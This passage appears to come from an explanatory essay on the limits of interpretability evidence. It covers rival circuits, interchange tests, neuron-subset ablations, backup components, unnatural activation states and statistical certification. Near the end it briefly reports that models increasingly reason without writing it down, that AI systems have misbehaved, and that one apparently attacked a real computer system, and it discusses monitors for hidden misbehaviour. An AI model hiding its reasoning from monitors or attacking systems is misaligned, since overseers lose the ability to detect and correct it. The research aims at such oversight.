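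One candidate algorithm for the small network answers "different" if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another answers "different" if OR and AND have unequal values. Both give the right answer for every input. Swapping each of the two units for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The "OR but not AND" algorithm agrees with the network in all 32, and the "unequal values" algorithm agrees in 30.

The two failures occur when a swap produces O = 0 and N = 1. The score is then −1, so the network outputs "same", while the algorithm outputs "different". No input can produce that combination, because whenever both inputs are 1, at least one of them is. Only tests that put the network in an off-support state can therefore distinguish the two algorithms. Anyone who cares only about how the network behaves in normal use has no reason to prefer one to the other.

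### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that before researchers interpret such results, they should specify the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish). If the only interventions allowed are swaps that produce natural states, the two algorithms for the small network are in the same equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

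They also sort claims by the evidence each one needs, using Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of claim | Question | What the evidence can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
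| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the chatbot refuses? | The edit works on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For a harmful prompt it answered, which edit would have made it refuse? | This edit would have worked in this run | Whether the edit works on other prompts |

A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, provides evidence of association. It may predict refusal well only because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both the probed activations and the refusal. This is the hidden-cause problem again, but inside a network researchers can test for it by editing activations.

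Steering adds a fixed vector to a network's activations. If this makes a chatbot refuse more often, the vector can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the network has a "refusal variable", as people often conclude, because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the vector may exploit shortcuts the network doesn't normally use.

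To see how common such overreach is, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which may just be conventional in the field, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

As with an input clamp, researchers can test whether a specified edit to a deterministic network's activations would have changed an output by running the network on the same prompt with and without the edit. Joshi and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about this kind of counterfactual, which they describe as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out what the chatbot would have done if it hadn't recognised a request as harmful, researchers must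 first establish which activations carry that recognition and what should stay fixed when they change it.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Equivalence classes can be very large even in tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the same task as the small network above. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the units and connections that links the inputs to the output.

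Researchers tried the field's two main strategies on a network that computes XOR. In one, they removed everything outside a circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. It did so perfectly for 85 circuits. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the units feeding into it. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

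The other strategy was to start with two candidate algorithms and search for units that could represent their intermediate steps. This produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

One unit can have several labels. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when exactly one is 1, and 2.0 when both are 1. The unit computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5. Both labels can be consistent with the rest of the network if other units carry the information each label omits.

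The 85 circuits may not all be competing explanations. The test doesn't require a circuit to be as small as possible, so a working circuit would still pass with an unused connection added. The perfect mappings for two different algorithms are more troubling, because they suggest different accounts of the network's intermediate computations.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the work with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about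 four gates.

That reduction leaves some hope that the problem is smaller in large language models, which learn many tasks at once. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They admit that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

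*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm. A perfect interchange score is therefore informative only if the researcher limits how complex the mapping can be.

### Whether different circuits do different things

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different compute different things. In their main task, a language model had to copy from a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token (a word or part of one) occurred in the training data, and added a control that drew tokens in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits for each band and three for the control, 75 in all. They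 used a program called ACDC, which repeatedly cuts the connections whose removal changes the output least.

The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped the model copy tokens from the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands supported the same conclusion. Even repeated extractions from one band gave different circuits, which suggests that ACDC was selecting among interchangeable parts.

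A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In six of them, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed a band-specific advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points. It also didn't test individual token positions or features within a component.

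The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide all this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the extraction rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The copying results make the large circuit counts of Méloux and colleagues less concerning, since many of those circuits could perform the same computation with interchangeable components. They don't explain why different algorithms passed the same test. The phrase "one mechanism" in the title is also stronger than the evidence supports. The evidence shows no reliable difference between frequency bands, but this doesn't establish that only one description fits the model.

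By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit extracted from one variant of a task could work poorly on another, and that one faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms that serve different examples. These findings may well be compatible with those on copying. Changing how common the tokens are is a mild variation, and a model would probably copy rare tokens by the same method as common ones.

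Whether a circuit appears stable or task-specific also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks used largely the same ones. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an algorithm without having to name it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether the variants' activations are as similar across the two models as within each.

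They tested it on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. This is a good test because they knew which algorithm each network used.

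For real language models, the method requires a circuit that someone has already found, because the circuit is used to determine which parts can be safely altered. If that circuit is wrong, the comparison may be wrong too. A match between two models would also not show which of several algorithms they share.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

Demonstrations in language models often involve editing a group of neurons at once. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. One of his examples is a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

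Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. He used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons that he selected himself, so his results don't test Goodfire's group directly. He measured all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group.

His first experiment used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He measured the answer margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Setting all 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the same group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these results showed that the neurons stored the model's knowledge of the capitals.

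Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they had for other capital questions, and this had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a difference of only about 0.12 from question to question. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model needed, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because random neurons don't supply the steady signal.

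The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the first-step answer, Simba, above the final answer, Scar.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
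|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all 12 flipped the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where patching 12 random neurons did | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flipped the Lion King answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Unlike the capital-city neurons, these were specific to their question. They had much the same effect when Yavuz rephrased it, and little effect on other questions. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by about half as much as the matching activations did, so part of the effect was just disruption.

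The disjoint subsets show that the full group was not necessary, but they may reflect how close the model was to changing its answer as much as how it is organised. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, regardless of where the margin starts. If it starts at 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that can do it. If it starts at 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight share at least four.

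Yavuz's data fit this pattern. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with margins below 4, and for only 4 of the 13 questions with larger margins, though he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were also close to additive. His counts apply only within each selected group of 12, and he identified the disjoint subsets by their margins without checking what the model would write.

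### Backup components and self-repair

Redundant neurons can all be active at once, like the inputs to an OR gate. In other cases, one component becomes active only when another fails. Yavuz cites earlier work on GPT-2 Small, which found backup attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that take over after researchers ablate the main ones. He also cites work on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer.

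Suppose a main unit A has a value of 4, its backup is B = 4 − A, and the score is A + B. In a normal run B is 0, so A supplies the whole score. If we ablate A, B rises to 4 and the score doesn't change. If we ablate A but hold B at 0, the score falls from 4 to 0. Because B is a mediator, the total effect of A is 0 while its controlled direct effect is 4. Someone who saw only the total effect might wrongly conclude that the network had not been using A.

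Neurons that contribute in parallel can produce Yavuz's disjoint subsets without any compensation, so the subsets are not evidence of self-repair. To look for self-repair, a researcher could run the same ablation twice, once letting later layers recompute their activations and once holding those activations at their original values.

Redundancy also helps explain why circuit discovery is unstable. Makou and colleagues note that when a network has several routes to an answer, a program that prunes connections one by one has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the inputs can change which ones it keeps. Joshi and colleagues conclude more generally that patching identifies a sufficient way to control a behaviour, and that further tests are needed to show that a component is necessary or unique.

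### Activations the network never produces

An edit can combine natural values into an unnatural state, as with O = 0 and N = 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, making enough of these edits is certain to produce some unnatural states. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1, which includes (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the second coordinate of (0, 0.9) into (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from its centre. The paper also found that several kinds of intervention produce unnatural states in practice.

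Unnatural states can make an unused unit look important. Suppose unit C tracks a feature but has no effect on the output, while unit D is always 0 but would add twice its value to the output if it became active. A researcher patches the network along the diagonal direction, which mixes C and D equally. In the run that supplies the new value, C is 1 and D is 0, and in the run under test both are 0. The patch sets both to 1/2, so the output rises by 1. This increase comes entirely from activating D, but it makes the network appear to use the feature that C tracks.

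*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* credits Makelov and colleagues with discovering this problem, and notes that Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is. Some divergence is harmless, so the difficulty is recognising the harmful cases. The paper contributes examples in which the researchers know which interventions are harmful, and uses them to score detection methods.

One remedy is to move edited activations back towards states the network naturally produces. This makes the edits less likely to activate dormant pathways, but it also rules out informative tests. In the small network, a rule against unnatural states would have removed the only two swaps that could distinguish the algorithms. As with off-support inputs, losing such tests matters to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour but not to someone who only wants to understand normal use.

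### Statistical guarantees for intervention tests

The effect of one edit in one run is exact, but researchers usually report an average over a sample of inputs and edits. They may also check the results as they arrive and stop when the average looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, corrects for this.

The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the average covers. The method then calculates a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with, say, 95% probability, however often the researcher checks the results. The method also lets the researcher sample likely failures more often, and reweights those results so that the average still describes the original population. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the observed variation needed 10 to 30 times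 fewer runs than a simpler one.

In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a digit-recognition network by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then swapped random sets of the remaining units between pairs of images and checked whether the compressed network agreed with the original. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed network agreed 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify that agreement was at least 90%. With a 50% chance, the same network agreed only 69% of the time. The 99% and 69% figures measure different quantities, so neither is the network's "true" fidelity.

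In a second experiment, Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 Small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads, for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Each circuit recovered 96% or 97% of the original behaviour on average and took fewer than 120 runs to certify at 90% or more. The certificates rule out sampling luck, but they can't show which circuit is the mechanism, since all five passed. Asiaee says the method addresses estimation rather than identification.

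### Explanations that only have to work

Researchers may not need a unique explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned that year from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks practical safety problems and measures progress by experiment. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control a model, even if a different explanation would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to their own results, and note that Wu and colleagues used a similar argument in the dispute over dormant pathways.

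Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. These probes failed when the data changed. They argue that the original data were not enough to determine which features would carry over to new conditions.

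This reply is strong when a tool has to work under conditions that nobody can test in advance, such as a new kind of attack, but weaker when developers can test the tool where they will use it. Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Steering may need only the right group of dimensions, while editing a single fact may require the exact feature. The two sides therefore disagree more about how far to trust test results under new conditions than about what counts as a good explanation.

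Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways whose causes need investigating.

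These aims need different evidence. A monitor that flags hidden misbehaviour can rely on association, as long as the association lasts. An investigation into why a model attacked a real computer system needs interventions, and usually a counterfactual about that particular run. In such an investigation, backup components and rival circuits could lead investigators to blame the wrong part. Cammarata is more optimistic than either company about fully understanding networks. But even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still have to work out which neurons a given answer depended on.

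### A network's mechanism and causes in the world

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and found the one correct account of a network, that account alone would reveal nothing about causes in the world that the network learned from. For example, the formula that forecasts drownings from ice cream sales only multiplies sales by 0.002. Its mechanism is completely known, but giving away ice cream would not cause drownings.

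The same is true of a network with a rich internal model. If patching showed that changing its unit for a switch changes its unit for a lamp, researchers would learn only that the network treats the switch as affecting the lamp. Training on misleading records could have produced the same link between the units.
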